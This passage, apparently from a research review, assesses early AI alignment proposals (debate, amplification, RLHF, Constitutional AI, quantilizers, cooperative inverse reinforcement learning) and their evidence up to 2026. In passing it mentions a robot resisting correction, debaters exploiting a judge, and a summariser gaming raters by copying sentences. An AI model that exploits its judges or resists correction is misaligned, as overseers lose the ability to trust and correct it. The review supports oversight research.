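Extra copies are useful to the extent that a person or system can recognise good work, and this selection can also go wrong. In another test, with attempts by the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, the system that compared two attempts preferred the correct one only about 54% of the time, and the method recovered 24% of the possible gain. These figures rose to about 59% and 40% when the researchers gave the system more information about the surrounding code. A system that consistently prefers the wrong attempts can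 make the result worse.

The copies in this experiment worked alone. The most striking example of a team working together is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found that it can. The agents took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

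A large team of AI agents can produce difficult new ideas, which Yudkowsky doubted in 2018. But he was doubting teams of much weaker workers, whereas each of OpenAI's agents used a very capable model. The result also doesn't show how much the agents gained from working together. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare the team with a single agent given the same computing budget, or with the same number of agents working without communicating.

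The team may also have had a head start, because OpenAI began the work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Even the news that a problem can be solved would help a team decide what to work on. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, complained that OpenAI started only after learning of their work. Willison reports that, according to Buckmaster, OpenAI answered that its model did not look up user data.

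### Why the proof checker matters

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a Lean version, which took another 17 hours to translate and check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to trust the agents or read what they wrote to each other. People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that is far easier than checking the proof.

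Amplification was meant to work without an outside check like Lean. If a step in a Lean proof is wrong, the check fails, but a wrong reply in amplification can pass unnoticed into the next round of training. Lean plays the same role here as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero, but no program can check a comparison of two transit systems this way.

The Navier–Stokes result is therefore strong evidence that many copies of a model can do work that people have failed to do, but weak evidence that people could rely on such work without a checker. The agents reached a correct solution before the Lean version existed, so their own checking was good enough in this case. It would be useful to know how often such teams accept a proof that Lean then rejects.

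### Why nobody has run the full loop

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have run the full loop on open-ended questions. Several projects include some of its steps:

- *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a training method called "Distillation and Amplification". But the model learns from 5 million examples produced with a stronger model from DeepSeek, whereas amplification is supposed to improve a model when there is no stronger one to copy.
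- *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* proves that a single model can learn to replace a group of models by training on questions without known answers. This is the distillation step alone, carried out once.
- In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own chains of reasoning, keeping those that led to correct answers. The model did learn from its own extra work, but the answer key decided what it learned.

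Simpler methods have probably reduced the demand for amplification. Developers now routinely train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, and the length of models' reasoning has been growing an estimated fivefold each year. When a single model can read a whole document and reason about it at length, there is less reason to divide the work. Where an answer key or a proof checker exists, developers can also use it to grade answers during training, which avoids the risk of errors building up from one round to the next.

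The questions that amplification was designed for have no such check, so the loop is hard to test as well as to run. Someone who completed three rounds on questions of economic policy would struggle to show that the third model was better than the second. The difficulties with the upper levels of the book summaries also suggest that training may become unstable before it gets that far.

These reasons explain why researchers have neglected the full method, but they don't show that it would fail with capable models. Book summaries would be a good place to try again. Current models can read an entire novel, so a laboratory could train one to summarise a book in one go, the step that Wu and colleagues left out. The laboratory could then use that model to help people judge summaries of an author's complete works, and measure whether the errors grew.

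## Separating influence from correctness

Nobody has published a run of the full amplification loop, but several people who worked on the idea went on to develop methods that AI companies now use. Those methods don't necessarily count as a success for amplification, because a method that resembles an earlier proposal may have come from somewhere else.

### How to trace descent

Of the four senses of "foundational", descent is the easiest to grant too quickly, because a citation looks like proof of it. Four questions give a more reliable answer:

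1. What reasons did the later researchers give for their work? A proposal that appears among their reasons probably mattered more than one that appears only in a survey of related research.
2. Did some of the same people work on both? If so, they could have carried the idea across, though they may have had other reasons for the later work.
3. Did the later method borrow a specific part? For debate, this might be an opponent who gains whatever the other side loses. For amplification, it might be training a model to imitate the combined work of its own copies.
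4. Would the method probably have appeared anyway? Signs of this include other groups building something similar at the same time and ordinary commercial reasons for wanting it.

Nobody can answer the fourth question with certainty, but it largely determines how much credit the earlier proposal deserves.

### Training language models on people's preferences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-2, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage. After 5,000 of these comparisons, people preferred the trained model's cheerful or vivid continuations to the original model's more than 85% of the time.

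Ziegler and colleagues cited debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling in their opening paragraph as reasons for working with language. In their conclusion they wrote that all three methods require people and models to communicate, and called their own work "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language". They also had practical motives. For example, automatic scores were poor guides to the quality of a summary, and it is hard to define the goal of a conversation without asking the person taking part.

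All three researchers who wrote the debate paper worked on the project, so the link through people is just as clear. But no specific part of the method came from debate or amplification. RLHF came from the 2017 work on human preferences, which preceded both 2018 papers, and the penalty came from research by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

Work like that of Ziegler and colleagues would probably have appeared without the two proposals. In the same year, Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a model to write summaries using a reward learned from human ratings, and other groups had already used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. Ziegler and colleagues worked with larger models and more kinds of tasks, so the proposals may have brought this research forward and influenced who did it. Because developers now use RLHF widely, that could be the proposals' largest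 practical effect so far, but it doesn't depend on either proposal being right.

The project also gave an early example of the problem that debate and amplification were meant to solve. The summarising model learned to copy whole sentences, and the paid raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were looking for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing between several. OpenAI later trained models to write such criticisms, and four of the eight authors later worked on its book summaries.

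### How much Constitutional AI took from the two proposals

Bai and colleagues gave four motives for Constitutional AI, which trains a model on its own judgments under written principles. The first was to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, which is also the aim of debate and amplification. The others were to stop the assistant from dodging questions, to make its principles visible, and to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed.

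"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes its method as an extension of RLHF. The main text cites debate and amplification only once, in its discussion of related work, as examples of proposals for scaling supervision.

The personal links are stronger. Dario Amodei co-wrote both 2018 papers and the paper by Bai and colleagues. Amanda Askell, who with Irving had made the case for all-human debates, also co-wrote the latter. Bai and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussions. However, their contribution statement credits the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, in discussion with Askell and two others, and Kaplan did not co-write either of the 2018 proposals.

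Bai and colleagues' method does not use an opponent or split questions into parts, as debate and amplification do. They said other work was closer to its main components. They considered the self-criticism step very similar to work on critiques by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, and saw some resemblance between their principles and the rules DeepMind had used for a chatbot called Sparrow. Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so debate may have had some indirect influence.

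Developers also had a good reason to invent something like Constitutional AI without debate or amplification. RLHF typically needed tens of thousands of human labels, and language models were becoming good enough to supply them. The two proposals probably helped make AI supervision a familiar goal at Anthropic, but the evidence doesn't support calling Constitutional AI a version of either, so its success doesn't count as a success for them.

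### A different method called debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, May 2023) introduced a method that has little in common with the 2018 proposal except its name. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree.

One of their examples concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The right total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One copy began with 225 and the other with 595. After reading the other's answer, the first copy changed its total to 560 and then to 595.

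With three copies and two rounds, the method improved ChatGPT's accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems:

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Majority vote among copies | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Multi-agent debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Multi-agent debate clearly beats majority voting on arithmetic, but its lead on school mathematics is within the margin of error. It also uses more computation, because each copy of the model has to answer more than once.

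Du and colleagues took inspiration from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. They called the 2018 debate paper the most similar earlier work but pointed out that people judge the debates in that proposal. Multi-agent debate has no judge, and the copies earn no reward for exposing errors. They cooperate, and agreement usually ends the discussion. Du and colleagues found that the copies sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer. Gains from this method therefore show that models can improve their answers by discussing them, but not that a weaker judge can supervise the models.

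The shared name also makes citation counts misleading. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on recommending things users wouldn't expect, cites Irving and colleagues in a section on multi-agent debate. The sentence describing their work is almost identical to one by Du and colleagues, so the citation probably came from their paper. The citation adds to the 2018 paper's total but isn't evidence that the proposal influenced recommender systems.

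### Debate and amplification in current plans

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They planned to focus their research on supervising advanced AI "most heavily on debate", because theorists could study it before superhuman AI existed and language models now made some experiments possible. They were less hopeful about weak-to-strong generalization, which relies on a strong model learning the right lesson from flawed supervision, because nobody understood well enough how models generalize.

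The company followed through on this plan. Zachary Kenton and Jonah Brown-Cohen, both core contributors to it, have since published new work on debate. Amplification has a much smaller role in the plan. Shah and colleagues describe it briefly among other recursive methods and note that people have to combine the answers themselves at first.

They don't assume that debate will succeed. A second line of defence, including monitoring and access limits, is meant to prevent severe harm even if training produces a misaligned model. They also call the whole approach a research agenda with many unsolved problems.

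In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose scalable oversight as its first focus and debate as its worked example, although it did not think debate was ready. The team wrote that theory predicted debate and other scalable oversight methods would not reach even approximate honesty, because of obfuscated arguments. It used its safety case for debate to find the gaps in the argument and turn them into separate problems for specialists in fields such as complexity theory and cognitive science.

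One commenter didn't expect debate to work but thought many of these problems would be worth solving anyway. A proposal can therefore guide useful research even if its central claim is false. Experimenters have already taken up some of the institute's ideas. For example, Carro and colleagues tested panels of several judges, which Irving and the institute had suggested.

The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects and said the programme's funding totalled £27 million (UK AISI, 2026). The institute is interested in improving existing methods, including debate, and it wants new benchmarks in two areas, one of which is scalable oversight. Only part of the £27 million supports work on debate, so the total is a poor measure of confidence in the method.

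Anthropic has said since 2023 that it trains its Claude models with a constitution, and OpenAI has described training its reasoning models to consult written safety rules. No developer appears to have announced training a released model through debate or repeated rounds of amplification. But companies disclose little about their training, so they may use parts of either method without saying so.

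The latest research also suggests that debate isn't ready for routine use. Kenton and colleagues report that it makes reinforcement learning harder and the software more complex. They also can't yet explain in detail why debate kept their judge reliable, which makes it hard to predict whether it would do so on other tasks. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues called debate a promising training method but said that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge was still an open problem.

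### Proposals that received less attention

Debate has attracted years of work, so judging early alignment proposals by its record probably makes them look better than they usually turn out to be. Four other proposals from about the same time provide a useful comparison.

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2016. An ordinary optimiser takes the action with the highest score, which may be one that exploits an error in the scoring. A quantilizer starts with the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring share *q* of them. This limits the expected harm:

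expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted source

If a person would cause a disaster once in 10 million decisions, a system that picks from the best 1% of that person's likely actions would do so at most once in 100,000.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, proposed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour, which gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. In 2017 Ryan Carey pointed out that a robot with a mistaken model of the person might still resist correction.

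The other two are recursive reward modeling and market making, which Hubinger proposed in 2020. In market making, one model predicts what a person will eventually believe about a question, and a second model is rewarded for finding arguments that change the prediction. The goal of training is a prediction that no further argument can change.

| Proposal | What a real test needed | What happened |
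|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | A source of ordinary human actions that is safe enough to sample from | Carey found in 2019 that they beat simpler methods on three small simulated tasks |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A good model of how people's behaviour reflects their goals, and a way to plan without knowing the goal | Early tests used simple games; in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that reduced the work people had to do in Minecraft |
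| Recursive reward modeling | Assistants that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone | OpenAI tested AI critics, the first step, but has published no test of the full recursion |
| Market making | Models that can argue well and predict what people will believe | Researchers had published no realistic test by October 2025 |

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists market making among methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks, along with recursive reward modeling and amplification itself.

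None of these histories shows that a proposal was wrong. Some proposals lost attention because developers found easier ways to get part of the benefit. For example, the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used limits how far a model can move from its original behaviour, much as a quantilizer does. They credited Jaques and colleagues with the idea, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the penalty came from quantilizers. RLHF may similarly have reduced interest in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because asking people which output they prefer is simpler than inferring their goals from everything they do.

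Of these six proposals, which include debate and amplification, debate seems to be the only one with published results from training a large, capable language model under a weaker judge. Six hand-picked examples are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that debate is unusual. Debate is easy to turn into an experiment, since researchers can start with two prompts and a judge. This helps explain why it has more evidence than the other proposals, but it doesn't make debate's central claim more likely to be true. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues described debate's experimental record as mixed.

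### Was it worth starting so early?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work on threats to humanity's survival. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant problem may choose the wrong risk or the wrong solution, do something others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools will make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

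On the other hand, early work is especially valuable if it changes the direction of later efforts, improves people's skills or brings more people into the field. Ord thought such work could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. Some research also has to happen in stages, each relying on the one before, though Ord was less sure how much this mattered.

The early start helped debate most in its theory. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, and theorists then needed several rounds of work to reach the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. If they had started in 2023, when models first became able to debate, they might still be working on the earlier stages. But more people might have shortened those six years. UK AISI thinks most of the open problems are independent and that they could occupy ten times as many theorists.

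The field also gained experienced people. Irving took the work to the UK AI Security Institute, and several Google DeepMind researchers have now spent years on debate. This makes early work look better even on Ord's pessimistic figure. Even if a year of research in 2018 was worth only a tenth of a year in 2025, it would make up the difference by leading to nine-tenths of a year of later work that nobody would otherwise have done. That is a low bar, but some of these researchers would probably have done other useful safety work without debate.

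Starting early had less effect on experimental methods. Consultancy, the comparison Elasky and colleagues still used in 2026, dates from 2023, when researchers could already run experiments with GPT-4. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had little effect on how researchers later tested debate in language.

Amplification illustrates the case for waiting. Much of Ought's work with volunteers prepared for using workers with little time or context, and developers turned out not to need such workers. Shah and colleagues recognise the danger of unneeded preparation and recommend putting off work on risks from capabilities that nobody can yet foresee. They expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps, so researchers should have some warning.

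But there may be little warning before powerful AI arrives. Ord relied on surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. By 2025, Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, 12 years after the debate paper. The training study by Kenton and colleagues came three years after the first debates with GPT-4, and judge hacking remains unsolved. Waiting until 2023 would have saved some effort on toy experiments but left much less time to deal with problems that theorists and human debaters could find without a capable model.
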